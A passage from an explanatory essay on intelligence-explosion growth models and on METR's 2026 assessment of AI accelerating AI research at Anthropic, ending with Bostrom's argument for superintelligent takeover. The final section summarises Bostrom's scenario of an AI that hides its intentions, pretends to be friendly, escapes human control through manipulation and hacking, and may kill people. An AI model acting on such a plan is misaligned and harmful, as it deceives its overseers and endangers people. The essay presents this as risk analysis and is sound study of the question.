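For p = 1.5 this is 1 / (0.1 × 0.5), or 20 years. If p is less than 1, A^(1−p) grows without limit, and so does the time. At p = 1 the time is ln(A/A₀)/k, which also grows without limit.

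Real growth would not follow the formula exactly, but *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity* (Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari, 2025) shows that A still reaches infinity no later than T if it always grows at least as fast as k × A^p, with p above 1.

### Von Foerster's doomsday

One equation of this type, the 1960 population model that Thorstad recalls, has already reached its predicted date. Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues at the University of Illinois developed it. Most animals compete for food, so their populations grow more slowly as their numbers rise. Because people can communicate and work together, von Foerster thought that a larger human population might cope better with nature and grow faster. Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, calls the result a surprisingly accurate model of population history. The model fitted 24 estimates, from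 the time of Christ to 1958, with a typical error of about 7%.

In the best fit, p was about 2.01 and the population equaled 179 billion divided by roughly the number of years left until 13 November 2026. The population would become infinite on that day.

| Year | Equation (billions) | Actual population (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1990 | 5.1 | 5.3 |
| 2000 | 7.0 | 6.2 |
| 2010 | 11 | 7.0 |
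| 2020 | 29 | 7.9 |
| 2025 | 131 | 8.2 |

The day has passed, with about 8.3 billion people alive. According to TIME's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D.*, von Foerster did not really believe the population would become infinite and used the equation as an illustration.

If a model reaches infinity at a finite date, something it leaves out must take over before then. We can't learn from the model what that will be or how long before the date it will happen. For population, it was mainly falling birth rates. The equation required the growth rate to keep rising, from 1.5% a year in 1960 to 3.7% in 2000, but the actual rate peaked at just over 2% in the 1960s and then fell. Because population was already above the curve, it stayed above it until the 1990s, so anyone who watched only the total would have noticed the failure about thirty years late.

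A model can also be useful before it breaks down. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2026) doubts that anyone working on such models expects a real quantity to become infinite. They claim that the hyperbola could describe a large part of the rise. If it held for AI over several orders of magnitude, its later failure would not be very reassuring. But von Foerster's equation fit two thousand years of data and then held for only one more doubling after it was published.

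### Jones's research equation

The equation so far does not explain where p comes from. The economist Charles Jones proposed a model of research in 1995 that does:

dA/dt = δ × L^λ × A^(1−β)

Here A is the level of technology, L the number of researchers and δ their basic productivity. The exponent λ accounts for researchers duplicating each other's work. If λ is 0.6, doubling the number of researchers working at once makes progress only about 1.5 times as fast. The exponent β measures how much harder ideas become to find as technology advances.

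If L stays constant, p equals 1 − β. Since β is positive, p is below 1, and a fixed research staff cannot sustain even exponential growth. To keep technology growing at a constant rate, the staff has to grow at β/λ times that rate. Chip density doubled about five times while the research effort behind it doubled once, so β is about a fifth of λ for chips.

Now suppose AI systems do all the research. The amount of research labour is then the compute available to run them, C, multiplied by how efficiently the software uses it. If A measures this efficiency, L = C × A, and Jones's equation becomes

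dA/dt = δ × (C × A)^λ × A^(1−β) = δ × C^λ × A^(1+λ−β)

When C is fixed, this is the original equation with p = 1 + λ − β. Growth explodes if λ is greater than β, that is, if the extra research labour from better software outweighs the growing difficulty of improving it further. Replacing people with machines adds λ to the exponent because each improvement now enlarges the workforce.

If λ is 0.6 and β is 0.4, for example, p is 1.2 and each doubling takes 13% less time than the last. If the first doubling takes a year, A grows a thousandfold in just under six years and reaches infinity in less than eight. If β is 0.8 instead, p falls to 0.8, each doubling takes 15% longer than the last, and a thousandfold increase takes twenty years.

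*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) lists published central estimates of λ/β ranging from 0.83 for computer chess to 1.89 for language models. Most of the uncertainty ranges include 1, the threshold for explosive growth. Ord uses the letter r for p, while others use it for λ/β, so values of r are not always comparable across papers. An r of 1 gives exponential growth under either definition, but an r of 1.5 can mean quite different speeds.

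This model also differs from the intelligence explosion that Good described. A is the efficiency of AI researchers who are as good as people, so its growth increases their number but not their intelligence. Ord calls this a "labour explosion" and treats it as a lower bound, since the AI researchers could also work on making themselves more intelligent, and presumably would if that were more productive.

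### Solomonoff's example and a one-month floor

Ray Solomonoff's *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (1985) contains the earliest model of this kind. In the model, the price of computing halves every four years as long as only people do the research. Once there are as many artificial computer scientists as human ones, the price halves every two years, and later halvings come even faster.

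How soon Solomonoff's equations reach infinity depends on how much people spend on the machines each year. If the yearly budget would buy, at the starting price, enough machines to match the entire human community of computer scientists, the equations reach infinity after 4.6 years. With a tenth of that budget they take 11 years, and with a hundredth 21.5 years. Spending a hundred times less makes the time less than five times as long, because most of the growth comes from falling prices.

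Solomonoff wrote that infinities in science usually show that the equations are breaking down, and he did not take this one literally. He expected the artificial community to become at least 100 times as large as the human one within those 11 years. He also admitted that past success was his only justification for assuming that new technologies would keep making computers cheaper.

Ord gives a simpler version, the speed explosion that Chalmers describes. AI researchers first double the speed of computers in two years, and each later doubling takes half as long as the one before. The total time is

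2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 4 years

During those four years the researchers complete infinitely many doublings. Towards the end they would have to design, build and install a new generation of computers in an hour, then in a second, then in a millionth of a second.

Suppose instead that no doubling can take less than a month. The first five doublings take 24, 12, 6, 3 and 1.5 months, as before. The sixth would have taken three weeks without this limit, but it takes a month, as does every later doubling.

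| Time since the start | Speed without a floor | Speed with a one-month floor |
|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 2 | 2 |
| 3 years | 4 | 4 |
| 3 years 9 months | 16 | 16 |
| 4 years | infinite | 64 |
| 5 years | – | 262,144 |
| 6 years | – | about 1.1 billion |

Growth is now an ordinary exponential with a doubling every month, so there is no singularity. But computers still become 4,096 times as fast every year. Rejecting the infinity does not mean rejecting step 3, because superintelligence requires only a finite amount of improvement.

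### Ord's theorem

Generation time is Ord's term for how long one pass round the feedback loop takes, from one AI system to the improved successor it helps build. Differential equations such as dA/dt = k × A^p leave it out, because they treat every tiny improvement as if it immediately helped to produce the next. In practice, an AI company has to design, train and test a new model before the model can do any research.

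Ord therefore counts the passes one by one. Let T₁, T₂, T₃ and so on be the time each pass takes, and let ΔA₁, ΔA₂, ΔA₃ be the gain in A on each. His theorem is that A reaches infinity at a finite date if and only if both of these conditions hold:

- The times T₁ + T₂ + T₃ + … add up to a finite total.
- The gains ΔA₁ + ΔA₂ + ΔA₃ + … grow beyond every limit.

If the total time for all passes is infinite, only finitely many passes finish before any given date, and finitely many finite gains cannot make A infinite. If the total gain is finite, A stays bounded however many passes there are. If the total time is finite and the total gain is infinite, infinitely many passes finish before a finite date, and A exceeds every level by then.

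Exceeding one condition by a wide margin does not make up for failing the other. Suppose the passes take 1 year, 1/2 a year, 1/3 of a year, 1/4 of a year and so on. The total time grows without limit, though very slowly, so there is no singularity even if every pass multiplies A by an enormous and ever larger factor. If the passes instead take 1 year, 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, the total is about 20 months, and A reaches infinity in that time even if the gains shrink from 1 to 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on. A singularity therefore depends far more on how quickly the passes shorten than on how much each one achieves.

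Any lower limit on the generation time violates the first condition, but growth can still be faster than exponential. If every generation takes exactly a year and squares the capability of the last, A goes from 2 to 4, 16, 256 and 65,536. The number of doublings itself doubles every year. After ten years A has 309 digits, but it remains finite at every later date.

Ord thinks other researchers have neglected growth that is faster than exponential but has no singularity. The equation dA/dt = k × A^p cannot produce it, because growth is exponential or slower when p is at most 1 and reaches a singularity when p is above 1. Other differential equations can. If dA/dt = A × log A, for example, A grows as a double exponential. Kurzweil preferred this form in a 2003 exchange with Vinge and Moravec, because he found it hard to see how a finite world could produce infinite knowledge. Such cases are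 rare among differential equations, since a slight change in the formula turns them into another kind of growth. But if the generation time has a lower limit, all growth that is faster than exponential is of this kind.

Suppose a company reports that its AI improved by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after. If the monthly rate keeps rising by ten percentage points, A never becomes infinite. But anyone who assumed the power-law equation would conclude that the growth was hyperbolic and calculate a date for the singularity. Ord concludes that measurements over a limited period can neither prove nor rule out a coming singularity, because whether one occurs depends on how the process behaves at levels nobody has reached.

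Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, reached a similar result about generation time by a different method, using the reproduction number R from epidemiology. If a small improvement in AI's research ability leads to a larger one after one development cycle, R is above 1 and improvements amplify. More money and researchers speed this up, but the rate of amplification cannot exceed ln(R)/τ, where τ is the length of the cycle. With R at 2 and a six-month cycle, an extra gain can at most double every six months, however much research the company does.

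Burtsev also shows that R can be above 1 for the whole industry when it is below 1 for every company. Suppose each improvement at either of two companies leads, on average, to 0.7 further improvements at the same company and 0.4 at the other, through published papers or shared tools. Neither company could sustain the process alone, but together they have an R of 1.1. Estimates of R for a single company could therefore miss an explosion that involves several.

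According to Ord, the length of a generation depends on the type of self-improvement loop. Some loops take decades, such as developing a successor to the machines that print today's chips. Training a better model takes months. An AI can rewrite the software around it in seconds, but this soon stops helping if the model itself stays the same. In the course Ord thinks most plausible, growth is exponential at human speed, then faster than exponential while machines take over the research and the generation time falls, then exponential again at machine speed. It finally levels off as A approaches some ceiling.

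Ord's result makes the literal singularity very unlikely, but it gives much less reason to expect the stages before it to be slow. He acknowledges this, noting that if AI only made research ten times as fast, with no further feedback, the world would still get a decade of progress every year.

The theorem also settles part of the dispute about how to measure intelligence. Thorstad's chess example showed that the same progress can be linear on one scale and exponential on another. Replacing A with its logarithm does not change whether it reaches infinity, because the logarithm of a quantity that grows without limit also grows without limit. A problem arises only when one measure can become infinite while another cannot. For instance, if a machine stops making mistakes, the average time between its mistakes becomes infinite, while its reliability only reaches 100%. Ord warns that METR's time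 horizon could become infinite in a somewhat similar way if an AI did every task of the kind METR sets perfectly, even though that AI might still lack creativity or the ability to learn on the job.

### Whether compute becomes a bottleneck

Jones's equation includes researchers but not the computers they need for experiments, which are one of the bottlenecks Forethought describes. Whether a fixed amount of compute would hold back millions of artificial researchers depends on whether research labour and compute are substitutes or complements.

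Two inputs are substitutes if plenty of one can make up for a lack of the other. A company with many excellent researchers might need less compute because they choose their experiments carefully and learn more from small ones. Inputs are complements if each is of little use without the other, like lorries and drivers. Economists measure how easily one input can replace another with the elasticity of substitution, σ, which is 0 for inputs that work only in fixed proportions and above 1 for substitutes.

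The table shows how much research gets done if labour multiplies while compute stays fixed. It uses the standard constant-elasticity formula and gives both inputs equal weight.

| Labour | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 | σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 1.8 times | 3.2 times | 4.3 times |
| 100 times | 1.98 times | 10 times | 30 times |
| 10,000 times | just under 2 times | 100 times | 2,550 times |

If σ is below 1, there is a ceiling that no amount of labour can exceed. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) works out how the condition λ > β depends on σ. If σ is above 1, the condition stays the same. If σ is exactly 1, only part of the extra labour counts, so λ multiplied by labour's weight must exceed β. If σ is below 1, β must be negative, meaning that ideas get easier to find as research advances. Whitfill and Wu consider this fairly implausible,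 since human researchers alone would then be enough to cause an explosion.

To estimate σ, Whitfill and Wu looked at how AI companies responded to prices. Compute has become far cheaper relative to researchers' salaries, so if compute and researchers are good substitutes, companies should have shifted heavily towards compute. They compared compute per employee with the ratio of wages to compute prices, using 27 yearly observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. When that ratio rose by 1%, compute per employee rose by about 2.6%, which gives a σ of 2.58 and implies no bottleneck.

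In a second model, researchers need experiments close to the size of the leading AI models. Those AI models have grown so quickly that a single experiment has become more expensive, even though each calculation costs less. The estimate of σ in this model is −0.10, which is impossible in theory but statistically indistinguishable from zero. A value of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

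Neither estimate deserves much confidence. Whitfill and Wu had no data on how much compute each company used for research, so they assumed it was always a third of what the company used for training, the ratio one news report gave for OpenAI in 2024. As they acknowledge, this in effect holds the number of large experiments constant over the whole period, and the second estimate depends on that number. The first estimate fell from 2.58 to 0.89 when they calculated compute prices differently. Their own condition for an explosion becomes much stricter below 1, though they call the results of their checks qualitatively similar.

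The question behind the two growth models is whether small experiments show what will work in large ones. The scaling laws are a reason to think they often do, since researchers used these laws to predict the loss of large AI models from that of small ones. But some methods help only at large scale, so a small experiment would miss them.

Even if σ is below 1, the ceiling on research may be high. With equal weights, unlimited labour can multiply research by 2 if σ is 0.5, by 16 if σ is 0.8, and by 512 if σ is 0.9. A σ of 0.9 would therefore prevent an explosion in the mathematical sense but still allow centuries of research in a year.

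### Efficiency and capability

Karthik Tadepalli, an economist at the research organisation GovAI, objects to another feature of Jones's equation, which treats all research labour as one quantity, so that enough weak researchers can always replace a strong one. This implies that some number of first-year computer science students could together do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli finds this implausible, and it is equally doubtful that many copies of a mediocre AI could match a good one.

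His model, published in October 2026, divides AI research into tasks. Capability is the share of these tasks that AI can do at all. Efficiency is how much work AI does per unit of compute on the tasks it can do. An explosion with fixed compute and a fixed human staff requires both to improve fast enough:

- Efficiency: λ × η > β
- Capability: λ × μ > (1 − σ) × β

When A rises by 1%, efficiency rises by η% and the share of tasks that only people can do shrinks by μ%. In this model, σ measures how easily one research task can replace another. If η is 1, the first condition is the familiar λ > β.

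If only efficiency improves, AI does its own tasks almost instantly, but the tasks left to people still hold up the work. If only capability improves, AI takes over more and more tasks, but the artificial workforce does not grow because the same amount of compute has to cover all of them.

To test whether the conditions hold, Tadepalli compares each kind of progress with the growth of research staff. He estimates that the efficiency of AI software grows by a factor of about 2.5 a year and the staff of leading AI companies by a factor of about 2.4. Each doubling of research therefore yields 1.07 doublings of efficiency, just above the one doubling that an explosion requires.

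Capability is harder to measure because nobody has a complete list of AI research tasks. Tadepalli uses METR's time horizon instead and assumes that AI can do every task shorter than the horizon and none that are longer. He estimates from the lengths of METR's own tasks that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the remaining work. If AI could do half of all research, one doubling would raise its share to 80%. He attributes a little under half of the horizon's growth to better software and the rest to compute, which his model holds fixed. The resulting figure for capability is 3.45, well above the threshold of 1.

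These inputs are all uncertain, so he drew 200,000 random combinations from their plausible ranges.

| Result | Share of draws |
|---|---|
| Both conditions hold | 49% |
| Only capability improves fast enough | 37% |
| Only efficiency improves fast enough | 7% |
| Neither does | 7% |

Tadepalli warns that the 49% figure depends on the ranges he chose, so it is not the probability of an explosion. He has more confidence in the finding that efficiency is the more likely obstacle, because it was the weaker of the two in 80% of the draws. Knowing the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, more than knowing all the other inputs combined would.

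Estimates of that rate differ enormously. One, based on the falling price of running models that reach a fixed score on a science test, is a factor of 3.2 a year. For another, researchers retrained old model designs with and without particular innovations and found that most of the gains between 2012 and 2023 appear only at large scale, and that the rest amount to about 9% a year. This second estimate may be more relevant to an explosion with fixed compute, since AI systems could not then rely on improvements that need ever larger training runs.

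The model leaves out some factors that could slow growth and some that could speed it up. It includes the compute that runs AI researchers but not the compute for their experiments, so it cannot produce the bottleneck that Whitfill and Wu investigated. AI also never does every research task in the model, and an AI with better judgement than any human researcher counts only as a more efficient one. Because the model is a differential equation, it also has no generation time, and every explosion in it reaches infinity.

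At Tadepalli's central estimate of 1.07, an explosion would take years to become apparent. If λ and η are 1 and efficiency is what limits progress, that estimate corresponds to a p of about 1.065, and each doubling takes only 4% less time than the last. With a first doubling of one year, AI would become a thousand times as efficient in about eight years, compared with ten years for plain exponential growth, and the equation would take more than twenty-two years to reach infinity.

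## Evidence that AI is speeding up AI research

An intelligence explosion would begin with AI speeding up AI research, and researchers can look for that speedup well before any explosion becomes apparent. In November 2026, METR published the most detailed measurement of it so far, which covered only one company, Anthropic.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a team spent eleven weeks, from 12 August to 29 October, reviewing Anthropic's internal data. Anthropic provided benchmark scores for its released and unreleased models, figures on training methods and compute, forecasts for future models, and interviews with staff. It declined a few requests, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*.

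Anthropic combines its benchmark scores in its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025 the index has risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Overall, METR judges that Anthropic now improves its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-defined tasks, but would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3.

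The estimated speed-up depends on which model marks the break from the old trend. The blog post *Over eight months of progress in two* reports estimates that Anthropic made when it introduced Claude Mythos Preview in April. If the trend breaks at Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, growth rises from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year, a factor of 1.86. If it breaks one model later, at Opus 4.6, growth rises from 15.7 to 67.4 points a year, a factor of 4.28. The higher figure is based on little more than the two months between Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview.

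Ord, whose theorem about generation time appears above, thinks the scores show a smaller speed-up because Mythos came from a much larger training run, and such runs usually bring a jump in ability that does not recur. 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that covers AI risk, reports that progress is only about 1.4 times as fast if the jump is counted separately. On the old trend of 15.5 points a year, a single jump of about eight points would account for the difference between 1.9 and 1.4. *Over eight months of progress in two* puts the rise from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview at about eight points, but ordinary growth would explain two or three of them. By this rough estimate, Ord's correction is a little too large, but a good part of the measured acceleration could still be one jump.

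The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris replied that the scores were only the part of its evidence that Anthropic allowed METR to publish, not the main reason for its conclusion. That may well be true, but outsiders can't check it.

METR also repeated the calculation with other statistical methods and other sets of benchmarks and models, and nearly every version gave a figure of around two. Anthropic's speed-up looks smaller in comparisons with other companies' models, which could mean that Anthropic was catching up. Tadepalli tested the result against public data, hoping to cast doubt on it, but says he ended up convinced.

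The index mainly covers tasks that are easy to check, so it could overstate progress on work that is harder to check. It could also understate progress. For example, AI's scores in mathematics have not accelerated much, even though AI systems have begun to solve famous open problems.

### What caused the speed-up

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Its best guess is that about 80% of the acceleration comes from Anthropic's use of AI in its own research. On that estimate, Anthropic would be progressing at about 1.2 times its old pace without AI, instead of 1.9 times.

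Part of the argument that AI contributed to the acceleration is that other causes do not easily explain why it has lasted a year. A wave of hiring, a new source of data or a research breakthrough could have started it, and METR thinks other causes probably did play a large part in late 2025. The timing also fits, since the acceleration began at about the time Claude became able to write code on its own for hours. Anthropic's researchers told the team that AI mostly helps people do their work and seldom does important research alone, though they saw early signs of it doing so.

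Anthropic, which had the right to remove confidential information, redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, including most of the reasoning behind the 80%. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, conceded in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that this makes METR's work harder to check. He argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up would have helped other companies go faster. The 80% is therefore an expert judgement by people who saw the data, and both they and Anthropic's researchers are unsure how to interpret it.

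METR also checked whether limits on algorithmic improvement, data, or compute for training or experiments were likely to stop progress in the next twelve months. It found no evidence of a significant bottleneck, but its view changed several times as more information came in, and it says it is not confident in this finding. Anthropic redacted much of this analysis as well.

### Why Anthropic found no doubling in September

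Anthropic's safety policy contains a threshold for dramatic acceleration, and the company plans to have stronger security and closer monitoring in place by the time it is reached. According to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), the threshold requires that Anthropic observe or expect progress at twice the fastest rate it sustained before AI contributed much, and that the automation of research be a plausible cause.

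In September Anthropic published a system card (the technical and safety document that accompanies a new model) for Claude Opus 5.5. Anthropic found no sustained doubling and put the speed-up at 1.5 times or more, a figure Mowshowitz (2026) cites in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. This is compatible with METR's result, because the scores of released models alone can be read as a single step up at Mythos followed by growth at the old rate, which is not a sustained doubling. The later card for Claude Haiku 5.5 gave 1.7, and the estimate reached 1.9 only when METR added models that Anthropic had not released. That is still below two, though the confidence interval extends well above two.

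In August, Anthropic told the public only that progress had sped up by less than a factor of two. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the company's unpublished numbers, according to 80,000 Hours. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models of mid-July posed little catastrophic risk but thought they might already have crossed the threshold.

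On 10 November Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold. It based this on expected future models and its overall rate of progress, according to the stock-market filing quoted in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026). A day earlier, it had judged that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold. The two statements are consistent because the policy counts expected as well as observed progress.

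### The laboratories' own figures

AI companies have published many other figures about how much AI helps them. The companies measured these themselves, and most are harder to interpret than METR's.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company added to its products and systems in May. The typical engineer was adding eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic calls this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity, since more code is not necessarily better code. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, calculated that eight times the code would still make researchers more than twice as productive if the code is as good and as concise as before. Others at METR disagree.

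Anthropic also asks its staff how much more they produce with AI than they would without it. In March, the median answer among 130 researchers using Mythos Preview was about four times as much. By October, users of the best internal model put the figure at around twelve times. METR treats the October answers, which came from informal polls on the company's chat system, as very weak evidence. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that people answered with little thought and that a gain for one person does not mean an equal gain for the whole company.

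Such answers may well be unreliable. In a 2025 METR experiment, experienced programmers took 19% longer on tasks where they could use AI, yet believed it had made them 20% faster. Newer models seem to make programmers faster, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026). Participants in a METR survey (2026) reported working three times as fast with AI, but estimated that the value of their work had increased only 1.4 to 2 times.

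Tests of particular research tasks are more informative about what AI can and cannot do:

- Anthropic gives each new model a program that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the program faster. Claude Opus 4 managed a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Mythos Preview a 52-fold one in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach four. Such large gains are possible only because the original program leaves a lot of room for improvement.
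- In an experiment on whether a weak model can supervise a stronger one, two researchers closed 23% of the gap between the worst and best possible results in about a week. A group of Claude agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work. People chose the problem and the scoring, and the method did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models.
- Anthropic looked at 129 moments when a researcher had taken a wrong turn and asked Claude what to do next. Another copy of Claude preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to the researcher's choice 64% of the time. At 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, it preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time.

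These results suggest that Claude is far better at carrying out experiments than at choosing them. Anthropic agrees that people still have the advantage in research judgement, but argues that most progress comes from routine work.

Anthropic also publishes an index of research automation, which estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research work in August 2026, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models to make these estimates. The index measures how much of the work Claude leads, not how fast the work gets done. A company could hand a quarter of its research to AI without speeding up much if that quarter wasn't causing delays.

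OpenAI made a similar claim in *Research acceleration* (September 2026), which announced that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that completes well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days. People still set the priorities, and more than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range needed human help. OpenAI's next goal is an automated AI researcher by March 2028. It has not allowed an outside study like METR's, so its claims rest on its own measurements.

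### The sceptics

In September 2026, the technology writer Ramez Naam examined OpenAI's results on real research tasks and found no upward trend. This counts against the view that AI will soon take over research. It counts less against METR's finding, because a model that fails to complete a research task can still save a great deal of time for a researcher who directs it.

The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas object that each unit of AI progress costs more than the last. Bloom and colleagues found the same pattern in chips. This pattern does not by itself rule out an intelligence explosion, but it does mean that a company can speed up for a while just by spending more.

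Tom Cunningham and colleagues (September 2026) concluded that the feedback loops in AI development were not yet self-sustaining. A doubling of the pace, which sounds like evidence against this, is in fact compatible with it. Suppose people alone would produce one unit of progress a year. Each unit makes AI more useful for research, which yields another half unit, and that half unit yields a quarter. The total is

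1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 2

Research then goes twice as fast as it would without AI and stays at that speed. If each unit yielded 0.8 further units, research would level off at five times its speed without AI. The speed would keep rising only if each unit yielded at least one more, the threshold Burtsev describes with his reproduction number. METR's doubling alone cannot show whether Anthropic is near that threshold or only halfway there.

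### Cotra's estimate of the help researchers get

Ajeya Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the unredacted version. She argues that if AI doubles a company's overall progress, it must be speeding up the researchers by much more.

AI progress comes partly from more training compute and partly from better methods, and AI researchers mainly improve the methods. Suppose each used to contribute half. If the pace of progress doubles while compute keeps growing at its old rate, methods must improve three times as fast as before, because their contribution rises from 0.5 of a total of 1 to 1.5 of a total of 2. If methods used to contribute two-thirds, they must improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra settles on a range of two to three times.

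Finding better methods also takes experiments, and AI labour does not supply the compute to run them. Cotra assumes that labour and compute for experiments matter about equally, so that progress grows with the square root of labour. Improving methods two to three times as fast then requires four to nine times as much labour. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so she raises the requirement to roughly ten times as much. She means the equivalent of every researcher doing ten days' work in a day, rather than ten times as many researchers, who would get in each other's way.

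The result depends heavily on the square root, which corresponds to an elasticity of substitution of 1 in the previous section's table. With an elasticity of 2, three to six times the labour would be enough. With 0.5, no amount of labour could more than double the rate at which methods improve. Cotra acknowledges that the figure could plausibly be well above or below ten. She notes that her estimate matches the twelvefold gain that Anthropic's staff report, but the staff's answers are too unreliable to support it much. In the spring, Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* called even a fourfold gain of this kind very unlikely.

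Cotra considers METR's result the most important news about AI risk in the last couple of years. She writes that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Shlegeris now thinks there is about a one in three chance that a company builds superintelligence in the next year. Ryan Greenblatt, another AI safety researcher, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026 and now takes superintelligence within one to two years much more seriously. A somewhat more cautious joint paper by more than twenty researchers in September included some tentative extrapolations in which AI automates months-long research projects by mid-2028. All of these dates depend on the acceleration continuing to build.

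### Davidson's three stages

People have drawn two conclusions from METR's findings: that AI will soon automate AI research, and that progress will then keep accelerating until it produces superintelligence. In *Updates from METR report*, Tom Davidson (2026), a researcher at Forethought, considers the evidence strong for the first and moderate for the second. He divides the feedback loop into three stages and asks how much the findings should change people's minds about each.

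| Stage | How strong Davidson now thinks it is | What remains in doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Better AI provides more research labour | Much stronger than he thought | How much of the speed-up AI caused |
| More labour increases the total research effort | Slightly stronger | Whether experiments will run short of compute |
| More effort produces better AI | A bit stronger | How far non-AI causes made progress easier in late 2025 |

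The middle stage matters most for whether the acceleration compounds. Progress roughly doubled without faster growth in training compute, which counts against the view that extra labour is almost useless without extra compute. But Davidson finds a milder limit more plausible, with compute capping research at several times its present speed. A doubling is too small to test that, and it cannot show how far new methods depend on ever larger training runs.

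The speed-up could support the argument even if AI did not cause it. If the same amount of research now produces more progress, the last stage must be stronger than people thought. Davidson notes that this does not follow if something other than AI increased sharply, such as hiring or compute for experiments. He concludes that the evidence favours accelerating progress but that it "could still go either way".

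### What compounding would look like

If AI has sped up research only once, the pace will level off, but if the acceleration compounds, each new generation of AI will raise the pace again. The table gives an invented example of each case, and a third example based on Ord's reading of the scores. Each figure is the progress made in a half-year, measured in years of progress at Anthropic's old pace.

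| Half-year ending | One jump, then 1.4 times the old pace | Steady doubling | Pace rises by half every six months |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2026 | jump included | 1 | 1 |
| April 2027 | 0.7 | 1 | 1.5 |
| October 2027 | 0.7 | 1 | 2.3 |
| April 2028 | 0.7 | 1 | 3.4 |

In April 2027 the last two columns would correspond to two and three times the old pace. They would still be hard to tell apart, because METR's confidence interval ran from 1.5 to 2.8 even with a whole year of data. By October 2027 they would correspond to two and four and a half times the old pace, and the difference should be obvious.

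Faster progress alone would not be enough, because companies also keep adding people and computers. The question would be settled if the time it takes to halve the compute needed for a given level of ability shrank steadily from one generation of AI to the next, while staff and compute for experiments grew no faster than before. If researchers got more and more help from AI but the halving time stayed the same, it would mean that bottlenecks or harder problems were offsetting the help.

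Anthropic's policy could affect the result. On 30 November Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, announced that the company would wait 14 days before using a new frontier model in research meant to make later models more capable. He also asked Congress to require every leading laboratory to wait 60 to 90 days. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post, points out that nobody outside the company can verify such a pause. Fourteen days is short compared with the months it takes to train a model, but 90 days would lengthen every pass round the loop. Anyone measuring the pace would have to allow for that delay before concluding that the loop was weak.

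## From superior intelligence to decisive power

If the acceleration that METR measured at Anthropic keeps building, it could eventually produce a superintelligence. Step 4 is the claim that a superintelligence would also gain decisive power over people. Most of the case for this comes from Bostrom's 2014 book. *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, a map of the book's reasoning, states the premise very strongly, as the claim that an early superintelligence has the mental and physical means to bring any resources on earth, including people, under its control. This step covers only what a superintelligence could do with that power, because Bostrom discusses separately what it would want to do.

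### People and other apes

Gorillas are much stronger than people, but Bostrom points out that their fate now depends more on people than on the gorillas themselves. He attributes this to people's slightly larger set of mental abilities. If a small difference in intelligence gave people so much power over other apes, a much larger one should give a superintelligence even more power over people.

The computer scientist Ernest Davis objects that Bostrom considers only the last stage of this development. In a review quoted in *Superintelligence 8*, Davis notes that brains had already grown much more before people appeared, without a comparable gain in power. Bostrom expects a superintelligence to compare to us as we compare to mice, but Davis wonders whether the difference might be more like that between an elephant and a mouse. Elephants don't rule mice, even though their brains weigh about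 10,000 times as much.

A reader in the group suggested that human power comes mainly from storing and passing on knowledge, rather than from general intelligence. People 20,000 years ago had much the same brains as people today, but they had no writing, farms or power stations. This weakens the comparison as an argument about a single clever mind. But it is not very reassuring, because machines could be far better than people at sharing knowledge. Once AI systems can learn on the job, their owners could give whatever one copy learns to all the others.

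The comparison also can't show that one agent would take control, or that it would happen quickly. Humans took many thousands of years to dominate other apes, and they did it in many groups that often fought one another.

### The six superpowers

Bostrom lists six abilities that would be especially useful to an AI trying to take control of the world:

- intelligence amplification, to make itself more intelligent
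- strategizing, to reach distant goals in spite of opposition
- social manipulation, to win support and escape human control
- hacking, to steal computers, money and infrastructure
- technology research, to create weapons and surveillance systems
- economic productivity, to earn the money for everything else

An AI need not start with all six abilities. One that is very good at AI research could give itself the social skills it lacks. In Bostrom's scenario, the system first improves itself until it is superintelligent. It then prepares in secret, pretending to be friendly while it works out a long-term plan. Finally, it carries out the plan openly, perhaps starting by killing people to remove opposition.

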